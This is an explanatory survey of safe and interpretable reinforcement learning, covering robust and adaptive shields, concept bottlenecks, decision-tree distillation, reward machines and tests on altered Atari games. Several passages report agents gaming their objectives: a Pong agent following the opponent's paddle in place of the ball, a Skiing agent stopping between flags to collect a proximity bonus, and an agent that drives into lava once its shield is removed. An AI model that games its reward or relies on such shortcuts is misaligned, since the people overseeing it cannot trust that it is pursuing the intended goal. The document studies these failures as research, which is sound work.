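### When the probabilities come from data

Designers seldom know the exact probability of a slip, but they may have records from which to estimate it. Suppose a robot slipped on 2 of 100 attempts to cross a ledge, a slip always ends in a fall, and nothing after the ledge is dangerous. The estimated risk of falling is 0.02, so a shield that uses this estimate with a risk limit of 0.05 allows the crossing.

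Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a confidence interval instead of the estimate. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact one. For 95% confidence, its upper end is the slip probability at which two or fewer slips in 100 trials would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.070$$

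A robust shield uses the highest slip probability in the interval, about 0.07, and blocks the crossing. This rules out an acceptable action if the true probability is 0.02. If it is 0.06, the robust shield prevents a breach of the limit that the other shield would have allowed. A ledge with a slip probability of 0.06 produces two or fewer slips in about 6% of such samples. More data can narrow the interval. After 5 slips in 250 trials, the estimate is still 0.02, but the upper end falls to about 0.046, so the robust shield allows the crossing.

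A real model contains many such probabilities, and the guarantee requires every interval to contain the true value. To be 95% sure of 100 intervals together, the designer can allow each an error probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.05. The upper end for 2 slips in 100 trials then rises to about 0.12. No amount of data can prove that an event missing from the records is impossible. With no slips in 100 trials, the upper end at 95% confidence is still about 0.036. The method therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

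If the intervals contain the true values, every policy the shield permits meets the limit in the real environment. As the amount of data grows, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe one. The experiments used variants of the streaming, bomb and *Pacman* tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built on simple estimates often led to high rewards but frequently violated the safety limit when there were few samples. The robust shields met the limit but led to lower rewards when there was little data. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield that satisfied the limit.

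These tests can reveal large failures better than small ones. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes would complete all 15 without a violation almost half the time. The proof is stronger evidence for the exact limit if its assumptions hold, but it does not cover the safety of collecting the samples. The researchers drew them from a simulator, where they could try every action in every state, including those that lead straight to the ghost.

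### Shields that change during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the agent learns. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent trains by Q-learning, and after every 1,000 episodes the program updates its intervals and uses them to build a new shield.

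This creates a problem that a fixed dataset does not. A cautious shield blocks actions whose risk is uncertain as readily as those known to be dangerous. The agent never tries a blocked action, so the interval for its risk never narrows and the block may be permanent. For example, if the chance of an accident lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action. An optimistic shield would use the 10% figure and allow it, which produces data but also accidents.

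Brorholt and colleagues mostly kept the robust shield, but on 5% of steps, chosen at random, they let the agent pick any action, including forbidden ones. This weakens the safety claim during training, and they don't offer a guarantee for that period. Their shield also checks only a fixed number of steps ahead and doesn't track risks already taken, so it has the same weakness as the robot on the icy route.

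The table gives average results for the final policies over 100 runs on two tasks. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a well that can pull it in. In "crossroads", the agent commits at the start to one of two 100-step roads, and the more rewarding road is dangerous.

| Shield | Gravity: return | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: return | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
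|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Looks 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Looks 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Looks 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Looks 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

Although its training reward included a penalty for violations, the unshielded agent still ended almost every gravity episode in the well. The returns exclude that penalty. At the crossroads, a shield that checked up to 75 steps ahead worked no better than having no shield, because it detected the danger only when the agent could no longer change roads.

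Not knowing the probabilities reduced the agent's reward. In gravity, the agent earned 8.27 with the adaptive shield and 19.86 with a shield built from the exact probabilities, while the share of unsafe episodes was similar (4.0% and 4.5%).

More caution did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the standard settings and 12.9% when the program updated the shield every 250 episodes. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the agent first finding an imperfect route and using it often, which narrows the intervals along that route. Other routes keep their wide intervals and look worse, so the shield keeps the agent on the route it knows, even if a safer one exists.

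### Shields for agents that cannot see the whole state

All the shields described so far need to know which state the agent is in. The method in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) does not, because it keeps a list of every state the agent could be in. After each action, it works out every state the action could have led to from those on the list, then removes any that do not fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of avoiding danger, whichever state results.

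Suppose a robot stands on square 1 of a corridor with a pit at square 5. Each move takes it one square, or two with probability 0.1. After one move it may be on square 2 or 3. A two-square move from square 3 would end in the pit, so the shield blocks the next move, although the probability of falling is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the robot then sees a mark that exists only on square 2, the list of possible squares shrinks to that one and the shield allows the move.

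This method needs no probabilities, only a complete list of possible transitions. It gives the same strict guarantee as the classical shield and is similarly cautious. The main obstacle is the number of possible lists of states the agent could be in. A grid of 64 squares has $2^{64} - 1$ of them, about 18 billion billion. Carr and colleagues divide the problem into parts and build a shield for each, which also covers the neighbouring states the agent could cross into. If the grid is split into four quarters of 16 squares, each quarter has only about 65,000 lists, before counting those neighbours. They report that this makes shields possible in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle, and that shielded agents needed fewer training episodes than unshielded ones, especially when rewards were rare.

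### What the guarantees leave out

A shield enforces the rule as written. Suppose a designer closes a street to the taxi because children play there, and the children move to the next street. The shield will keep the taxi out of the empty street and its guarantee will still hold, but the rule will no longer protect the children. One of Pranger and Könighofer's code examples calculates the risk of an unsafe state within 15 steps, so it excludes a danger 16 steps away. Their software can generate readable models, which makes a faulty formula easier to spot but does not reveal that a rule is missing.

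The guarantee also depends on the model. Robust shields account for uncertainty in the probabilities, but only if the records come from the same conditions in which the robot will work. If the 2 slips in 100 were measured on a dry ledge, the interval doesn't apply to a wet one. Pranger and Könighofer's method can assume worst-case behaviour from other actors instead of using probabilities. This protects the agent from a pursuer that is cleverer than expected, but not from a second pursuer missing from the model.

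Finally, the shield needs a correct translation from the agent's sensor readings to the model's states. In TempestPy, the designer writes this translation by hand for most environments. If it maps a camera image of lava to a floor square, the shield looks up the risk of the wrong square. Carr and colleagues' lists handle observations that fit several states, but they also depend on the true state always being among those listed. The grid worlds in these experiments avoid this problem because the program has the exact position of everything.

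A policy trained behind a shield may be dangerous without it, because an agent whose forbidden actions are masked never learns what they do. Suppose a Q-learning table starts at zero and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step. The entries for permitted actions soon become negative, but the entry for driving into lava stays at zero because the agent has never tried it. If someone removes the shield, the agent drives into the lava because zero is the highest value in the row. Brorholt and colleagues' agent is partly protected from this because it sometimes tries forbidden actions and receives the penalty.

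Shields usually stay in place after training, and the guarantees for trained agents assume this. Unlike a privileged critic or teacher, a shield is therefore side information that the agent depends on for as long as it runs. The extra computation seems manageable in small models. In Heck and colleagues' largest task, with 87,000 states, the shield built from a log handled about 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 for the classical shield. Keeping the model accurate as the environment changes is likely to take more work.

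## Policies built from human-readable concepts and programs

A shield can keep an agent within a safety rule, but the agent's policy is often a neural network that people can't read. Side information can also determine the terms in which a policy is expressed. The designer chooses terms such as "passenger on board" or "distance to the ball", and training searches for a good policy that uses only those terms. This should make the agent easier to inspect and correct, although researchers have often assumed that people understand such policies without testing whether they do.

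### Naming what the agent sees

A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two parts. The first part, $g$, turns an observation into values for a list of named concepts. The second, $f$, chooses an action from those values alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

If a taxi has a camera, $g$ might output the taxi's square and whether the passenger is on board, and $f$ would receive only these values, not the image. Someone has to supply correct concept values for $g$ to learn from. The usual method trains $g$ and $f$ together to minimise the reinforcement learning loss plus a weighted concept error, and it requires concept labels for every image the agent encounters.

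*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) greatly reduced the number of labels. The method runs the current policy and keeps a random sample of the images, because consecutive images are nearly identical. Several concept networks then make predictions for the sampled images, and the method requests labels for the images on which they disagree most. If three of five networks predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The method trains $g$ on the new labels, freezes it and trains $f$ with rewards. The cycle then repeats, because the improved policy reaches new situations.

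| Task | Concepts | Labels with LICORICE | Labels with joint training | Concept error with LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 0.02 (squared error) |
| DoorKey (open a door with a key) | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 5% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 0% |
| *Boxing* | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 5% |
| *Pong* | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | clearly higher than with joint training |

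Both methods earned nearly as much reward as an agent trained on the true concepts. All three parts of LICORICE contributed. On cart-pole, for example, requesting all labels in a single round reduced the reward to 53% of the maximum, because the early policy had not reached the situations that mattered later.

The method needs fewer labels, but the agent may still need to practise for millions of steps. The labels came from the games' code or memory, not from people, so they contained few errors. Several of the *Pong* concepts have hundreds of possible values, and some depend on more than one image, so producing 5,000 exact labels would be much harder for a person than it sounds.

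Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, as the labeller. It mislabelled 13% of concepts in DynamicObstacles, where the agents earned 88% of the maximum reward, and 30% in DoorKey, where they earned 83%. The agents earned less than a quarter of the maximum in *Boxing* and *Pong*, where GPT-4o was wrong more than 80% of the time, and on cart-pole. Newer models may label more accurately. But in DynamicObstacles and DoorKey, the trained concept network had almost exactly the same error rate as GPT-4o, so training did not average out the labeller's mistakes.

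A language model can also generate a policy's predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the ghost is close". *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 method by Shindo and colleagues that does this for a policy combining logical rules with a neural network. This saves the designer work, but someone still has to check that each predicate is true in the situations its name implies.

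### Extracting a tree or program from a network

Named concepts help less if the part that chooses the action is itself a large network. One solution is to train a network first and then find something simpler that behaves like it. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues search a small programming language for a program that imitates the network. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced the same year, produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A tree for *Pong* might test whether the ball is more than five pixels above the paddle.

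*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes how to distil a trained network into a decision tree. The procedure first fits a tree to a record of the network's play. That tree then plays, and the network provides the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reaches. The procedure then fits a new tree to all the data.

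VIPER also gives each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's weight is the return that its worst action would lose. Suppose a state beside lava has a value of 10 and its worst action has a value of −10. Its weight is then 20, while a state on open floor where the worst action loses only 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. A small tree can't copy every decision, so the weights give priority to those where a mistake would lose a lot of return.

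Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 simplified policies in this way, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. The copies nearly always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but earned less reward on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Small networks tended to do best on the simple tasks and trees on Atari. A more interpretable policy sometimes earned more reward than a less interpretable one.

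Extracted trees can still be too long to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shorten them one edit at a time and keep an edit only if it passes a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss in performance is smaller than a limit set in advance. If the limit is 5 points, the edit stays when the data are compatible with a loss of 0 to 3, but the program reverses it when they are compatible with a loss of up to 7, even if the average loss was small. If every test compared the new tree with the previous one, ten edits that each lose 4 points could together lose 40. Comparing each new tree with the original would prevent this.

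### Writing the task as an automaton

A reward machine makes the task readable, but not necessarily the policy. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte et al., 2022) represents a task as a finite automaton, which has a few states and rules for moving between them when certain events happen. Each rule also specifies a reward.

Suppose the taxi's passenger always waits at Red and wants to go to Green, and the taxi senses only its own square. Three states are enough: the passenger is waiting ($u_0$), on board ($u_1$) or delivered ($u_2$).

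| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Pick-up at Red | $u_1$ | −1 |
| $u_0$ | Any other pick-up or put-down | $u_0$ | −10 |
| $u_0$ | A move | $u_0$ | −1 |
| $u_1$ | Put-down at Green | $u_2$ (end) | 19 |
| $u_1$ | Any other pick-up or put-down | $u_1$ | −10 |
| $u_1$ | A move | $u_1$ | −1 |

The rewards are the same as in the original taxi problem. The taxi's square doesn't show whether the passenger is on board, so the machine state records this. Q-learning then needs a table of 25 squares × 2 non-terminal machine states × 6 actions = 300 entries.

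The machine can also speed up learning. When the taxi drives north with no passenger, the learner can look up the reward the same move would have earned with the passenger on board, and so update two entries from one real step. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this extra data counterfactual experience.

This shortcut assumes that the taxi moves in the same way with and without a passenger. The machine also needs reliable event detection. If a sensor wrongly reports a pick-up, the machine moves to $u_1$ and the taxi drives to Green empty. A person can see from the machine which stage of the task the taxi has reached, but the policy within each stage may still be a neural network, which does not explain why the taxi turned left.

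### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which start from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. Functions written by people then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to act on the values of these named concepts, and VIPER turns the network into a decision tree.

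In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The researchers examined the tree for this game and found that it chose its move mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

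To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The tree and a standard agent trained on pixels both dropped to about the score of random play. Importance maps, which show the parts of an image that affect a decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles for the pixel agent. These maps don't show how the agent uses each object, so a person looking at them could easily have concluded that it was playing sensibly.

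To correct this, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The table shows its score on the ordinary game and scores for three other games, each averaged over three training runs. "Guided" agents used a vocabulary pruned by people, and in *Kangaroo* and *Skiing* they also received extra rewards.

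| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| *Boxing* | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| *Kangaroo* | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| *Skiing* | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

The *Pong* scores were nearly the same before and after the correction, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault. In *Boxing*, however, the guided agent did worse than the other two agents, perhaps because people had removed something it needed.

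In *Kangaroo* and *Skiing*, the agents with readable policies received extra rewards that the pixel agents did not, so their large gains are not clear evidence for readable policies. Named concepts made those rewards easy to write, however. In *Kangaroo*, where punching monkeys can score more than rescuing the baby kangaroo, a bonus for moving towards the baby led the agent to complete the level. In *Skiing*, the first bonus was for being close to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for speed.

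Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform about as well as pixel agents, but this result depends partly on the version of the game software. In *Kangaroo*, the same pixel algorithm scored 13,297 on an older version and 790 on the newer version in the table.

The choice of vocabulary mattered most for the trees. Without the calculated relations, the neural version of the agent got clearly worse in one of nine games, while the tree got worse in six. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time needs many tests to approximate it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses trees that can test weighted combinations of features, which reduces the number of tests but makes each one harder to read.

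### Concepts that carry extra information

The *Pong* agent's concepts were accurate, but the number labelled as the opponent's position also revealed where the ball was. A low concept error therefore doesn't show that the agent uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

Training the two parts of a bottleneck together can cause concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information about something else. Suppose $g$ outputs "door open" as a number between 0 and 1, and people read anything above 0.5 as yes. Training for reward could lead $g$ to output 0.8 when the key is on the left and 0.9 when it is on the right. The labels still look correct, but $f$ can infer the key's position from a value meant to describe only the door. LICORICE removes one cause of leakage by freezing $g$ while $f$ learns from rewards. Rounding every value to yes or no would also remove the extra information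 in this example, but $f$ would lose any indication of how certain $g$ was.

Unlike SCoBots, a multi-agent method by Zabounidis and colleagues has an optional layer that passes extra, unnamed values to the part that chooses actions. This can preserve reward when the list of concepts is incomplete, but the named concepts no longer fully explain the action.

Researchers can test what a concept does by changing its value and watching the agent's action. In DoorKey, Ye and colleagues changed only the concept for whether the door was open, and the agent chose a different action. They also corrupted each discrete concept with probability 0.2. The reward fell, then recovered as they restored the concepts one at a time. These tests confirm that the policy depends on its concepts, but restoring correct values cannot reveal that a policy misuses an accurate concept. Giving the *Pong* agent a false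 value for the opponent's position would have revealed this kind of misuse.

### Testing agents on altered games

The version of *Pong* with a hidden opponent is one of a larger set of altered Atari games. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) change values in a game's memory to recolour objects, remove enemies or rearrange a maze. They trained pixel agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on altered ones without further training. They also trained agents directly on the altered games and had small groups of people play both versions. Each pair of scores below lists the original game first.

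| Altered game | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the altered game | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16.0, −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 |
| *Freeway*: all cars the same colour | 31.4, 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: new maze | 2,312, 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, 6,149 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 1,838, 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 |

The agents clearly depended on details that people could do without. But the *Pong* agent, despite losing most of its advantage, still scored about as well as the people, who played badly in both versions. The failure in *Kangaroo* was different because the agent trained without enemies also scored zero, probably because removing the enemies removed the easy points that reward an agent early in training. The same change can make a game easier for a person who knows the goal but harder for an agent that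 learns only from points.

Blüml and colleagues extended the tests to agents whose input is a list of objects. In 17 games, they measured how much of its advantage over random play each agent lost when the game was altered. For example, the PPO agent's score in *Pong* fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent stood still. Random play scores about −20, so the advantage shrank from 38 points to 5, a loss of about 87%. More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games and then played an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in *Bank Heist* and fell more in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

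Changes of colour had little effect on the object-based agents, while the pixel agents often failed. In *Boxing*, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its character turned red. The object-based agents' advantage is partly built in, because they receive positions instead of an image, so their input doesn't include colour. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But when a change affected how the game worked, most object-based agents lost much of their advantage. An object list makes a shortcut such as following the opponent easier to detect, but doesn't prevent an agent from learning it.

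The pixel agent IMPALA, which has a larger network than most of the others and a different training algorithm, still scored above expert human level on average in the altered games. In *Pong*, its score fell only from 9 to 6. It lost more than half its advantage in 10 of the 15 games, so it did not generalise well overall, but its results suggest that network design and training can matter as much as the vocabulary. Training time also differed, as two types of object-based agent trained for 40 million frames and most of the others trained for 200 million.

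The original SCoBots experiments took object positions from the game's memory, which is far more reliable than recognising objects in an image. When the researchers simulated a worse detector, with 5% of objects missing and position errors of a few pixels, performance dropped noticeably only in *Kangaroo*. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the ready-made objects with ones found by components trained without labels.

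### Whether people understand the policies

The SCoBots researchers found the *Pong* fault by reading a tree, which is good evidence that a readable policy can help an expert, but their study had no human participants. Kohler and colleagues criticise work that calls a policy interpretable without measuring its interpretability, or that counts the nodes in a tree and treats fewer as better. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes needs only nine tests to reach a decision, so following a single decision takes much less work than the node count implies.

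Two proposed measures of a policy's interpretability need no human participants. They are based on Lipton's distinction between following one decision and understanding a whole model. The first is the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the second is the policy's size in bytes. Each policy is first rewritten as plain step-by-step code, because otherwise a network could look simple merely because it runs on fast matrix software.

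One of their examples is a complete policy for a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With position $x$ and velocity $v$, it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{push left: } 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$
$$\text{no push: } -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630$$
$$\text{push right: } -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$$

At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At the same position with $v = -0.02$, it pushes left. A reader can reproduce these decisions with a calculator, but it is harder to see that, near the bottom of the valley, the car pushes in the direction it is already moving.

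Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than formulas or neural networks. This agreement supports using the measures to compare types of policy. However, they cannot be used to determine whether named concepts make a policy easier to understand, because a computer runs a test on "distance to ball" as fast as a test on "x17", and the longer name takes up more bytes.

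Studies with people are less common and tend to test narrow skills. *ReShap* (2026) showed 50 participants situations from *Ms. Pac-Man* together with a decision tree, asked them which action the tree would choose, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust rating from 1 to 5. The tree outperformed the PPO policy, so using a readable policy did not reduce reward in this case. But the study used one game and one tree, with no other kind of policy for comparison. Because the participants had the tree in front of them, a correct answer shows that they could follow its tests. Trust is also a poor measure of understanding, since a person who had seen the *Pong* importance map might have trusted that agent too.

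In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two simulated agents search a disaster site and read plain-language explanations of their behaviour. They judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and used it to predict the agent's next move. Prediction is the more informative task, because a fluent explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong. The predictions also need to be checked against what the agent actually does, because if the explanation describes a simplified decision tree, a person can understand the tree and still be wrong wherever the agent behaves differently.

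A harder test would ask people about situations that differ from the ones they studied. For example, someone who understood the first *Pong* tree should have been able to predict that the agent would fail once its opponent was hidden.
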